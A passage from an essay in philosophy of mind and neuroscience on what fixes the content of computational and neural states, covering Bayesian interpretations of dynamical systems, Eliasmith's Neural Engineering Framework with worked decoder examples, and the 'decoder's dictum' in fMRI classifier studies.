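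For an ordinary two-level gate, Piccinini's account specifies only which input voltages produce which output voltages, because whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on which voltage we call 1. That may be enough for a theory of computing, but it is less satisfying for a theory of content, which was supposed to explain why a voltage stands for 1 and not for 0.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, thinks that Piccinini's account still depends on a hidden interpreter. Lerchner argues that computation could never produce consciousness, but one step in his argument concerns mappings in general. A circuit settles into stable voltages by its own physics, he argues, but only an agent with experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, can assign those voltages to a finite set of symbols. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series could stand for a melody,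 the same melody backwards or share prices, and no property of the voltages favours one of these. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Searle and others had already made the main points.

Ma and Kanai, who also write about consciousness, reply that Lerchner conflates operations that depend on an observer to different degrees. Naming states is one such operation, and choosing a system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to test it with is another. After making those choices, a researcher can look for the level of detail that best shows the system's own causal organisation. A choice of variables can be wrong about the system in a way that a name can't, because it implies predictions about what interventions will do. For example, someone who grouped 0.2 volts with 5.1 volts in the gate would expect them to have the same effect, and a test would show that they don't.

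This is a good answer on grouping. Lerchner's device is persuasive largely because he describes a single run of it, and as Ma and Kanai point out, a real mechanism is an organised space of possible runs. They grant that names depend on the observer, however, so there is little left to argue about on naming. They count a property as belonging to the system itself only if it survives every relabelling that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged. Giving a different output in one of the four rows of the truth table meets this test, but being an AND gate does not. They add that a system's causal relations to things in its environment also belong to its real structure, though they leave open whether those relations help determine what it computes.

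### Natural systems and their missing manuals

The maker of a logic gate can announce a convention for decoding it. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) call such human-built devices constructed computers, because an engineer chose the decoding map before the device ran. Cells, brains and insect colonies are non-constructed computers. Nobody specified a decoding map for them, so a scientist has to infer or impose one. Wolpert and Korbel also mention a hypothetical intermediate case, an alien computer that arrives with its instruction manual. No human built it, but people who read the manual would know the right decoding from the start.

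They argue that many physical systems carry out infinitely many computations, depending on the decoding. Their proof sketch uses systems that can run any program. Such a system starts in a state that encodes a program p and some data x, and ends in a state that encodes the result of running p on x. If the encoding is restricted to starting states that combine one particular program, p′, with any data, the system computes whatever p′ computes. The same can be done for every other program.

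This is less troubling than the rock. Each program uses its own starting states, much as a laptop does different things when different software is opened, and the proof doesn't show that any single run can be read in two ways. Wolpert and Korbel raise a harder problem when they also claim that natural systems often allow many computations even when they can't run every program. They call the question of which one is "the" computation ill-posed, but think the field has to answer it anyway. Trained neural networks raise the same problem. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn that without some principled restriction, every network represents all possible logical knowledge.

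### Readings that have to follow from one another

The remedies so far restrict how states may be grouped or how a mapping may work. Another approach restricts what the states may represent, by requiring that the contents of successive states make sense as a series. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) develops this approach for systems that someone wants to describe as learning from evidence.

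They start with a machine, which consists of a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An interpretation adds two things. The interpretation map ψ takes each internal state y to a belief, meaning an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses about something hidden. A model φ gives the probability of each input s if a hypothesis h is true. In the simplest case the hidden thing doesn't change, and the interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

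ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σₖ ψ(k | y) φ(s | k).

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, and the sum runs over all hypotheses k. The equation requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the one a correct reasoner would reach from the old belief and the new input.

One example is a machine that watches coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. It can be interpreted as working out which of two biases the coin has. The two hypotheses are that the coin lands heads two times in three, or one time in three, and the interpretation maps the stored number n to odds of 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of the first. This is consistent because each toss changes the odds to the value the map assigns to the new n. At n = 1, for instance, the odds are 2 to 1. Another head doubles them to 4 to 1, the value for n = 2,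 and a tail brings them back to even, the value for n = 0.

It also leaves room for error, because Virgo and colleagues don't require the model to match the world. If the coin is fair, the machine's state at n = 2 still assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a false hypothesis. They point out that a system might make sound inferences in one environment and then move to another where those inferences no longer hold.

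But the same machine has other consistent interpretations. Suppose the two hypotheses are three heads in four and one head in four, and n maps to odds of 3ⁿ to 1. The equation still holds, but n = 2 now stands for 90 per cent confidence in a different hypothesis. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine can have several non-equivalent interpretations, and that its internal workings don't determine which is right. A later paper that builds on theirs, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), concludes that the choice belongs to the observer rather than to the system. Virgo and colleagues are a little less definite, and allow that a designer's intentions or a history of natural selection might settle it.

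The condition does exclude many rocks. If the same input could send a machine from its present state to any state, all those states would have to stand for the same revised belief, so they would not differ in content. This is true, or nearly true, of a rock that its surroundings push about at random. A rock with a reliable clock has no inputs, so if the hidden thing never changes, the rock's belief can never change, and nobody can read ABABABA into it. But the general form of the condition also covers hidden things that change. The interpreter can then suppose a world that alternates between A and B, and read the rock's odd-numbered states as certainty that the world is in A and its even-numbered states as certainty that it is in B. Each belief follows correctly from the one before, so the rock satisfies the condition.

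The gate also passes, under more than one interpretation. Suppose its inputs come from two car doors. On one model, high voltages come from shut doors, and a high output stands for certainty that both are shut. On another, high voltages come from open doors, and the same output stands for certainty that both are open. Each interpretation includes its own model, so each is coherent on its own terms.

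### Describing the system, and a circle

Rescorla thinks that much of the trouble comes from asking only whether a system has the right structure. On his view, a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, and models often describe more than structure. In his example, an architect orders a lift that implements a simple four-state model, with states such as "door open, first floor". The engineer delivers a box that never moves. It has the right buttons and a working door, but where the lift should change floors, a red light turns on or off. The box has the same pattern of states and transitions as the model. The architect fires the engineer, and Rescorla sides with the architect, because a model whose states refer to floors accurately describes only something that can travel between them.

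This rules out the wall as an implementation of any model that mentions particular things, such as lifts, keys or screens. It is less effective against Putnam's own example, the automaton that runs ABABABA. Rescorla discusses automata of this kind, which only cycle through a set of abstract states, and concedes that having the right structure may be enough to implement them. He acknowledges that his account has to borrow other people's remedies here, such as requiring natural states and reliable behaviour in cases that don't actually occur.

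He also holds that what a model describes depends on how people use it. He argues that this doesn't make implementation subjective, just as it isn't subjective whether a cook has followed a recipe's instruction to add salt, even though the recipe's words get their meaning only from how people use them.

By this standard, the table in volts is clearly an accurate description of the gate. Whether a model that uses the numbers 1 and 0 is accurate depends on what the gate's voltages represent. Rescorla describes a parallel case of two physically identical machines, one in a society that uses base ten and the other in a society that uses base thirteen. Each takes the numerals 115 and 20 and returns 15. In base ten, this is the remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In base thirteen, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, and the remainder is 5, but the machine has returned the numeral for 18. Rescorla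 concludes that, despite their identical internal physics, only the first machine implements a model for finding remainders.

Some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak, go further and hold that a system computes only if its states have content. Rescorla calls this the semantic view and rejects it as a general claim, because a lift can implement its model without representing anything. But unlike the other remedies, the semantic view gives a reason to prefer one reading of the gate, which computes AND if high voltage represents 1.

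But this help creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain content by implementation. If a system carries out one pair of mappings rather than another because of what its states represent, the explanation is circular. One way to avoid this is to let implementation cover only the structure and give content a separate source, in line with Williams's division of the questions, though the mappings then no longer explain content on their own.

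In the car door example, the help might come from the switches. Suppose a switch on each door puts a high voltage on its wire when the door is shut. A mechanic can call the gate an AND gate for "shut" or an OR gate for "open", and both descriptions imply the same thing about the doors. A reading in which high voltage means "open" contradicts them. It fits the gate's table perfectly, but the switch counts against it. Citing the switch isn't circular, because the switch acts on the wire whether or not the voltage represents anything. But it brings back the problem of the stuck float, since a corroded switch may put a high voltage on the wire when the door is open, and someone then has to explain why this is an error. It also doesn't help when the gate belongs to an adding machine, because no switch can connect a wire to the number 1.

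## A group of neurons that holds a number

Anyone who wants to know what a group of neurons represents has to work out both the encoding and the decoding by studying the brain. The Neural Engineering Framework is a method for doing this. Chris Eliasmith, who works in both philosophy and neuroscience, and Charles Anderson set it out in a 2003 book.

The framework borrows its idea of a code from engineering. Morse code, for example, has a rule for turning letters into dots and dashes and a rule for turning them back. In *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, Eliasmith (2003) says that neuroscientists usually describe only the encoding. They show an animal something, find cells that fire, and conclude that the cells represent it. He objects that the firing can't stand in for the thing unless a decoding could recover information about the thing from it. The framework therefore defines a neural representation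 by a nonlinear encoding and a weighted linear decoding, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed number and adds up the results.

### From a number to firing rates

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, begin with neurons whose rates follow a single quantity, such as how far the eyes have turned to one side. Some of these neurons fire faster the further the eyes turn right, and others fire faster the further they turn left. One equation covers both:

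aᵢ(x) = Gᵢ[αᵢ(pᵢ · x) + Jᵢ]

Here x is the value to encode, and aᵢ(x) is the firing rate of neuron i at that value. The preferred direction pᵢ is 1 if the neuron fires faster as x rises and −1 if it fires faster as x falls. The gain αᵢ sets how strongly x affects the current flowing into the neuron, and the bias Jᵢ is a background current that does not depend on x. The square brackets contain the total current, which the function Gᵢ converts into a firing rate. Gᵢ is nonlinear, if only because a firing rate cannot be negative.

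Suppose a neuron has a preferred direction of 1, a gain of 100 and a bias of 20, and G replaces negative currents with zero. At x = 0.5 the neuron fires 70 times a second, at x = −0.1 it fires 10 times, and at x = −0.5 it is silent.

For movements in a plane, x and p become arrows, and p · x is largest when the two arrows point the same way. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues reported that neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, which helps to control movement, each fired fastest when the arm moved in a particular direction. Stewart and colleagues match the data better by assuming that these neurons encode the arm's speed as well as its direction. A neuron's response to different directions then varies with speed, although its gain, bias and preferred direction stay the same, so testing only one speed would miss part of what the neuron encodes.

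### From firing rates back to a number

The decoding gives each neuron a fixed number dᵢ, its decoder, and estimates x as

x̂ = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ.

To choose the decoders, the framework uses least squares. It looks for the values that make the total squared error as small as possible over the whole range of x:

E = ∫ (x − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ)² dx.

At the minimum, the slope of E with respect to every decoder is zero. That gives one equation for each neuron j:

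Σᵢ Γⱼᵢ dᵢ = Υⱼ, where Γⱼᵢ = ∫ aⱼ(x) aᵢ(x) dx and Υⱼ = ∫ aⱼ(x) x dx.

Γ measures how far the activities of two neurons overlap, and Υ measures how closely a neuron's activity goes along with x.

In a two-neuron example, x runs from −1 to 1, and the neurons' activities are a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, −x). The two never fire at the same time, so their overlap is zero. Each neuron's overlap with itself is 1/3, the integral of x² from 0 to 1. Υ is 1/3 for the first neuron and −1/3 for the second, so the decoders are 1 and −1.

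The same procedure can find decoders for a function of x. To decode the absolute value |x|, we replace x with |x| in the formula for Υ. Both values of Υ are then 1/3, and both decoders are 1.

| x | a₁ | a₂ | Decoders (1, −1) | Decoders (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both decodings are exact, but these neurons don't allow an exact decoding of every function. The best decoders for x² are both 0.75, which give 0.75 at x = 1 instead of 1. A larger group of neurons with different gains and biases would do better.

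A weighted sum can decode the activity of cells that respond nonlinearly. According to the University of Waterloo's summary of the framework, the shape of the encoding doesn't determine what kind of decoding is needed, and nonlinear decoding generally recovers less than 5 per cent more information than linear decoding.

Real neurons send separate spikes rather than a steady rate, so the framework also needs a decoding over time. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a single hair on a cricket and recorded the spikes of the neuron attached to it. When they replaced each spike with the same short curve and added the curves together, the total closely followed the hair's movement. This shows what information the spikes carry, though not that the cricket uses all of it. In a brain, each arriving spike causes a brief current in the receiving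 cell. Eliasmith's *Neurocomputational models* treats these currents as the decoding curves, so researchers can measure this part of the decoding.

### Which decoding gives the content?

Suppose the two neurons respond to the position of a small light, with x = 1 when the light is 10 degrees to the right and x = −1 when it is 10 degrees to the left. Decoders (1, −1) give the light's position, and decoders (1, 1) give its distance from the centre. Both pairs meet the agreement condition perfectly, each for a different function, so the condition alone doesn't determine whether the neurons represent the light's position or only its distance from the centre.

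Eliasmith answers by distinguishing two uses of decoding. A representational decoder recovers the variable that the neurons represent, while a transformational decoder recovers some function of that variable, which is how neurons compute. To tell them apart, he proposes that neurons represent whichever decoded quantity all the others are functions of. This works well for the light. Anyone who knows its position can work out its distance, but someone who knows only the distance can't tell whether the light is on the left or the right. So if the brain decodes both, the neurons represent position.

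He admits that the rule fails when each quantity is a function of the other, and gives position and its square as an example. The square doesn't quite work as an example for the light, because squaring loses the sign of the position, but the cube would. He then appeals to the rest of science, saying that the represented quantity should belong to a coherent and useful theory. Physics describes things by their positions, not by the cubes of their positions, so by this standard the neurons represent position.

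That brings him close to Egan, who is a realist about vehicles but a pragmatist about content. Animals kept track of positions long before anyone had a theory of them, and it would be odd if the usefulness of physics to scientists determined what animals' neurons represented. But the choice between position and its cube matters less than it seems, because "the position is 2" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "the cube of the position is 8". The choice does change the size of an error, since an error that is constant on one scale grows along the other, as with the slide rule.

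The rule also depends on which decodings we count. If we count every decoding that is mathematically possible, the two neurons represent position whatever the brain does with them. Eliasmith seems to mean only the decodings that the system uses, since he holds that how a system uses a state probably helps to determine its content. On this reading, if an animal's later neurons only ever receive the distance, its two neurons represent distance, even though their activity still distinguishes left from right. If the animal then grew a connection that used the difference, the content would change to position without any change in the two neurons. This follows naturally if content depends on use, and it means that we can't tell what the two neurons represent by recording from them alone.

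The way a group computes its value can also mislead us about what it represents. Stewart and colleagues simulate a network in which one group encodes the strength of a stimulus, another encodes the amount of attention on it, and an output group receives the product of the two. If an output neuron's rate rises with stimulus strength when attention is 1, it falls with stimulus strength when attention is −1. The output neurons also fire identically for a stimulus of 0.5 with attention of 1 and a stimulus of 1 with attention of 0.5. Because their rates always relate to the product in the same way, Stewart and colleagues think it simpler to say that the neurons represent the product than to say that they represent stimulus strength and that attention keeps altering their behaviour.

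### Where the decoders are

The connections between neurons multiply firing rates by decoders, and a connection's weight determines how much current one neuron's activity sends into another. No separate part of the brain does this multiplication and outputs a position.

Suppose neuron j should encode the value that the first group passes on. By the encoding equation, it needs a current of αⱼpⱼx plus its bias. Putting the decoded estimate Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ in place of x turns this into a sum over the neurons of the first group, in which neuron i contributes

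wᵢⱼ aᵢ, with wᵢⱼ = αⱼ pⱼ dᵢ.

The weight wᵢⱼ is therefore the product of the sending neuron's decoder and the receiving neuron's encoder, where the encoder is its gain times its preferred direction. For example, a third neuron with a gain of 2 and a preferred direction of 1 needs weights of 2 and −2 from our two neurons to receive x, and weights of 2 and 2 to receive |x|.

Eliasmith accepts that, in this sense, neural systems never decode their own representations internally. He defends decoders as theoretical entities, which scientists accept because models that use them make good predictions. He and John Conklin built one such model of how a rat can head straight back to its starting point after wandering. The model has 4,000 spiking neurons, whose activity forms a bump centred on the rat's estimated location. When the simulated rat follows a circular path, the estimate drifts by 11 per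 cent, compared with about 100 per cent for an earlier model with 300,000 neurons. The model also predicts that a rat can keep track of its location even if its head points away from its direction of travel, which contradicts past models.

These results are good evidence for the model's weights, but we can still divide those weights into decoders and encoders in more than one way. If we double the decoders of our two neurons to 2 and −2 and halve the third neuron's gain to 1, the weights are still 2 and −2, so every current and every spike stays the same. But the new decoders return 2x, so the two neurons now seem to pass on a value twice as large. We could also reverse all the signs, which would exchange left and right. Similarly, according to the University of Waterloo's summary, nobody can read a decoder unequivocally off the weights.

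Rescaling the decoders doesn't change the ratio between them, so the weights still determine which function of x the third neuron receives, up to a scale factor that may be negative. Weights with opposite signs send it a multiple of x, and weights with the same sign send it a multiple of |x|.

The same freedom exists in a group that stores a value by sending its output back to itself. Some neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, keep firing after a brief flash until the animal gets a signal to respond. Our two neurons could do this if each had a gain of 1 and received the group's own estimate of x. Each would then excite itself with a weight of 1 and inhibit the other with a weight of −1. Suppose a flash has set their rates to 0.4 and 0. The first neuron sends itself a current of 0.4, which keeps its rate at 0.4, while the second receives −0.4 and stays silent. The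 pair therefore keeps holding a number after the flash. The loop alone doesn't determine whether that number is 0.4 or 0.8, because decoders of 2 and −2 with encoders of 0.5 and −0.5 would give the same four weights but make the number 0.8.

The light fixes the scale. A light 4 degrees to the right sets the first neuron's rate to 0.4, and one 8 degrees to the right sets it to 0.8. If we say that a rate of 0.4 represents a light 8 degrees to the right, that reading is wrong every time a light at 4 degrees produces the rate. The neurons' effect on the eye muscles can also fix the scale. If a rate of 0.4 makes the muscles turn the eyes 4 degrees, that is a reason to read it as a command for 4 degrees. But a reflection or a damaged eye could set the rate to 0.4 when the light is somewhere else, so, as with the stuck float, we need to know which occasions determine what the rate represents.

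### What the neurons are about

Eliasmith's theory of content is meant to answer that. In *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005), he describes representation as a relation between four things: a vehicle represents a content, regarding a referent, with respect to a system. The system is the whole nervous system, and the vehicles are neurons and groups of neurons. The referent is what the representation is about, and the content is the set of properties the vehicle ascribes to it. For our two neurons, the referent might be the lamp and the content "4 degrees to the right". The division between referent and content resembles Dretske's distinction between topic and comment.

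The decoders determine the content. They come from comparing a group's activity with the signals it represents, so we must first identify those signals. Under Eliasmith's rule for referents, which he calls the statistical dependence hypothesis, the referent is the set of causes on which the neurons' responses depend most strongly under all stimulus conditions. He measures dependence by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

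The rule requires causes because neural activity can correlate with things it doesn't represent. If two people look at the same cat, one person's neural activity may correlate more closely with the other person's than with anything about the cat. Eliasmith counts something as a cause only if it exchanges energy with the vehicle, and the two brains exchange none. The energy can flow in either direction, so neurons that command an eye movement can represent the resulting position of the eye, even though the eye reaches it after they fire.

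However, a neuron's activity usually depends most strongly on other neurons nearby. The rule would make those neurons the referent, and no state would be about a lamp or a cat. So Eliasmith excludes any cause that the computational description of the nervous system already covers. His dissertation applies this exclusion to emulators, parts of the brain that predict the feedback from an arm before it arrives. An emulator's activity may depend most strongly on the feedback signal, but the computational description covers that signal, so the referent is the position of the arm.

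### How a state can be wrong

Suppose a group of neurons normally responds to dogs, but one evening a cat sets it off. Eliasmith explains the mistake by applying his rule twice. Over all conditions, the group's activity depends most strongly on dogs, and this determines the decoders and therefore the properties the group ascribes. Under that evening's conditions, the activity depends most strongly on the cat, so it is about the cat, and the group ascribes a dog's properties to the cat.

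A critic might say that over all conditions the activity depends most strongly on the category "dogs or this cat", which would make the state true. Eliasmith replies that in other conditions this cat is much more strongly connected with a different group, the one for cats. The critic also cannot restrict the alternative to this cat on this evening, because the rule covers all conditions and the restriction excludes most of them.

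He also thinks that error comes in degrees. Someone who has just seen a black dog can say that it was black, and perhaps that it was a dark black, but will pick the wrong colour swatch if the shades are close enough. It would be harsh to say that they misrepresented the dog, because they were accurate at a coarse level of precision and inaccurate only at a finer one. A spike carries only about three bits of information, so every neural representation must be inaccurate at some level of precision. This fits the agreement condition, which already allows for a margin. Our two neurons may represent the light correctly to within a degree but not to within a tenth of a degree.

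The account works less well when a state loses contact with the world. The cat can serve as the referent because it affects the neurons. But if the loop of two neurons jumps to 0.4 in complete darkness, nothing external affects it. Under the rule, the state then has no referent, so there is nothing for it to misrepresent. The same problem arises with the stuck fuel gauge. Saying that the gauge is still about the tank because of how it normally works would mean giving up the idea that present conditions determine what a state is about.

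### Objections to the statistical rule

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that statistics can't give a state the right content when mistakes are common. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and a predator that avoids bees will avoid them too. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 such insects are bees, and that either kind sets off the predator's alarm state 60 per cent of the time. Bees then set it off 24 times and droneflies 36 times. If bees evolve to look less like their imitators, droneflies may also trigger the state more reliably than bees do. The rule then implies that the state is about droneflies, which makes it hard to explain why the predator refuses harmless food. Artiga and Sebastián also object that someone could change what the state represents just by killing some bees.

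Eliasmith's separation of content from referent doesn't help here, because the decoders come from matching neural activity to the referent. If the rule selects droneflies as the referent, the decoders will ascribe the properties of droneflies. He could reply that the predator can tell the insects apart in some conditions, such as close up in good light, and that these conditions count too. This reply helps only if the imitation is imperfect. Bees seem to be the right answer because the predator has an interest in avoiding stings, which isn't a statistical fact about its neurons.

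They also object that the rule picks causes that are too close to the animal. Activity in a face-sensitive area will usually depend on face-looking things at least as strongly as on faces, because the brain detects faces by how they look. Excluding the brain's own computations rules out other neurons as causes, but not patterns of light. Eliasmith partly answers this by requiring the rule to cover all stimulus conditions. When a lamp's brightness changes, the light reaching the eye changes, but neurons that encode the lamp's position can keep firing at the same rate. Their activity then depends more on the lamp's position than on any one pattern of light. But it may depend just as strongly on the presence of something that looks like a lamp in that position, and varying the conditions won't distinguish the two if the neurons respond equally to both.

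Artiga and Sebastián point out that many people define computation over representations, so we would have to know which states are representations before we could apply the exclusion. The circularity is quite direct in this framework, because the computational description includes the decoders, and finding the decoders requires knowing what the neurons represent. Eliasmith grants that identifying referents and identifying which groups of neurons are vehicles depend on each other. A scientist can still adjust both together until they fit, but several combinations might fit equally well.

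Some brain states also seem to represent other brain states. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that informational theories can't account for this. Eliasmith does allow one case. If someone watches a live scan of their own brain and thinks about a neural state they see there, the thought can refer to that state because no internal computation explains the link between them. But people usually think about their own thoughts without a scan, and then an internal computation presumably does explain the link.

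Another objection, from Artiga and Sebastián, concerns two groups that represent the same thing. A group in the visual cortex and a group in the auditory cortex may both track the path of the same moving object. If a thing's representation has to be the state most closely tied to it, only one of the two groups can represent the path. Eliasmith's definition of a referent doesn't obviously require this, but his answer to the dog-or-cat problem does. There he denies that the dog group refers to the cat in general, on the grounds that another group has a stronger connection with it. He needs a reason for ruling out the dog group that doesn't also rule out whichever of the visual and auditory groups has the weaker connection with the path.

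It is also unclear how far the framework's success with representing positions extends to representing dogs. A position has units, and an experimenter can compare the decoded number with the real angle. Eliasmith says that more complex properties will have complex units that nobody has yet determined. Stewart and colleagues model concepts such as "red" and "square" as lists of 100 numbers, which a group of neurons encodes just as it would encode a position. In a group of 5,000 neurons, they could destroy the half most specific to one list before the group's accuracy fell much. But they choose most of the lists at random, so decoding the activity produces only a list of numbers, and the modellers decide that the list stands for red.

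The framework offers an answer to an older objection that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised against theories that base content on both a state's causes and its use. They asked, "What keeps the two factors stuck together?" A state might have causes that suit the thought that water is wet but a use that suits the thought that four is a prime number. Eliasmith replies that in his framework every decoding estimates some function of what the neurons encode, so a state's use can't be independent of its causes. For example, no decoder can recover information about prime numbers from neurons that don't carry any.

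This rules out wild mismatches but not simple ones. Suppose a surgeon crosses the connections from our two neurons to the eye muscles, so that a light on the right makes the eyes turn left. The muscles now receive −x, which is still a function of x. A light on the right still causes the same activity in the neurons, but that activity now produces the movement suited to a light on the left. Most people would say that the neurons represent the light correctly and that the eyes respond wrongly, but the new decoding fits the encoding as well as the old one did. To call the new wiring a mistake, we have to appeal to something else, such as the animal's need to look at the light.

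## Brain scans: what a researcher can decode and what the brain uses

In the Neural Engineering Framework, decoders are part of a theory of how one group of neurons drives another. Researchers who scan brains usually fit decoders for a simpler purpose, which is to find out whether a computer program can use the activity in some region to tell two conditions apart. If it can, many of them conclude that the region represents the difference between the conditions.

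Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. A scan divides the brain into voxels, boxes a few millimetres across. A typical voxel in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing, contains about 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016).

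### Training and testing a classifier

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the usual method with an imaginary experiment in which people look at two striped patterns tilted at different angles over many trials.

1. The researcher records each voxel's response on each trial and selects the voxels of one region, such as V1.
2. A program fits a linear classifier to some of the trials. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the voxels' values with a threshold. The program chooses weights that separate the two patterns well.
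3. The researcher applies the classifier to the remaining trials, which played no part in the fitting, and counts how often it gives the right label.
4. The researcher repeats the fitting and testing with other trials held out, and averages the scores.

Researchers test a classifier on held-out trials because it has one weight for each voxel and can fit noise. With 200 voxels and 100 trials, some set of weights will almost always separate the training trials perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. On new trials, a classifier trained on those random labels would be right about half the time. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 new trials correctly, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about 3 per cent, and most researchers would call the result better than chance.

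Such a score shows that the activity contains information about which pattern the person saw. How much more it shows depends on how the test differed from the training. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a classifier that learns to tell a photograph of a cat from a photograph of a dog. If the test uses the same two photographs, they would expect it to succeed even with activity from the retina, where any two different images produce different responses. To find out whether a region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the classifier on animals it wasn't trained on.

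The weights can also mislead. Suppose a cat raises the first voxel's value by 1, a second voxel doesn't respond to animals at all, and the same large, random noise affects both. Neither voxel is much use alone, but subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and leaves 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The classifier therefore gives the second voxel a weight of −1, even though it contains no information about cats or dogs.

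### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use the name "decoder's dictum" for the principle that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In 2007, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Peter Bandettini came close to making this true by definition when they defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum in five steps.

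1. If a classifier can tell two patterns of activity apart, the activity contains information about the conditions that produced them.
2. If the brain uses a code, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A state represents something when it carries information about it in a form that the rest of the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers decode in much the same way as the brain does.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode some information, the brain can probably use it too, and the activity represents it.

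The fourth step is somewhat plausible because a neuron, like a linear classifier, responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. If a weighted sum of activity separates cats from dogs, a single later neuron connected to enough of the active cells could separate them too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas report that researchers sometimes call information that can be read out this way "explicit".

A linear classifier can't decode some information. Suppose two cells are each either silent (0) or active (1), and the property of interest is that exactly one is active. The weighted sum of their activity would have to exceed the threshold when either cell fires alone, but not when neither or both fire. The sum is 0 when both cells are silent, so the threshold can't be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, so the two weights together must too, and the classifier gives the wrong answer when both cells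 fire. A nonlinear classifier can handle this case easily. But a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could decode almost anything from almost any visual area, so few researchers would take its success as evidence about what the area represents. They regard linear classifiers as limited enough to avoid this problem.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers aren't limited enough. Their main examples come from vision, where scientists already know a good deal about what the cells do. One concerns MT, an area beyond V1 that specialises in motion. Most MT cells respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion at all. V1 has columns of cells that prefer the same orientation, but no such columns for direction of motion. Someone who trusted the dictum would therefore expect a classifier to do better with scans of MT. But in 2009 Seymour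 and colleagues reported an accuracy of 86 per cent for V1 and 65 per cent for MT.

A later study by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They found a bias in how voxels in V1 and the two neighbouring areas respond to different directions of motion, but none in MT. A classifier can use this bias even though the bias has little to do with how the cells encode motion. Seymour and colleagues had avoided drawing strong conclusions from the two percentages, because the areas might differ in their underlying organisation.

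The percentages are also hard to compare for a statistical reason. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a feature s as

I(s; r) / H(s),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the mutual information between feature and response, which Eliasmith also uses to measure dependence. For two equally likely directions, H(s) is 1 bit. If a classifier makes the same proportion of errors for each direction, an accuracy of 86 per cent corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.42, and 65 per cent to 0.07. But these are minimum values, because a better decoder might extract more. MT's true sensitivity could be higher than V1's.

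Even a real difference wouldn't show which area represents motion. Information can be lost along a causal chain but not gained, so if MT gets its information about motion from V1, it can't contain more than V1 does. By the same reasoning, the retina would contain at least as much as V1.

The dictum is a claim about evidence and can survive a few exceptions, so the motion example alone doesn't refute it. The more serious problem is that a linear classifier will often succeed in a region that receives visual signals, whether or not the region represents the feature in question, so its success is only weak evidence that the region does. This objection is strongest for scans, because no neuron receives voxel values. A classifier fitted to the spikes of individual cells at least uses signals that other cells receive.

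Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that a region doesn't represent it. Dubois and colleagues compared scans of macaques with recordings from single cells in the same face-sensitive areas. In the areas nearest the front, they couldn't decode the identity of a face from the scans, although the cells carried strong information about it.

### How much the brain can read

Pohl and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a decoding model. If researchers want to measure how much information a brain region contains, they should use whichever decoder performs best, however complicated. If they want to model how the brain obtains that information, they need a decoder that matches what later areas do, which is why they often choose a linear one.

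Pohl and colleagues doubt that anyone can fix this limit in advance. Single neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, and the brain has many layers of them. A second layer could detect that exactly one of two cells is active, even though no weighted sum of their activity can. Evolution may have favoured linear codes for features that are very important to an animal, because linear codes are easy to read. But Pohl and colleagues want experiments to settle how complex the brain's codes are.

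Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, add that the linear assumption can also be too generous, because a linear classifier may use every voxel in a region, while a real neuron has connections to only some of the cells there. They compare the retina to an encrypted file, which is readable only with the right decoder. The rest of a person's visual system can extract an object's identity from retinal activity, so in a sense the retina represents the object for that person, but not for an observer without the same decoder. If we allow decoders of any complexity, we risk saying that the retina represents everything the person can see or work out from seeing, but allowing only linear ones could miss codes that the brain uses. To choose which decoders to allow, researchers need to study the areas that receive the activity.

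### The cortex as receiver

de-Wit and colleagues make the receiver central to their criticism of brain imaging. They start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal along a channel to a receiver. In their view, most researchers implicitly treat the experimenter as the receiver and ask what someone could work out from the recorded activity. They ought to treat the cortex as the receiver and ask what other parts of the brain do with it. Heemskerk draws the same distinction when he separates a researcher's decoder from the brain's own.

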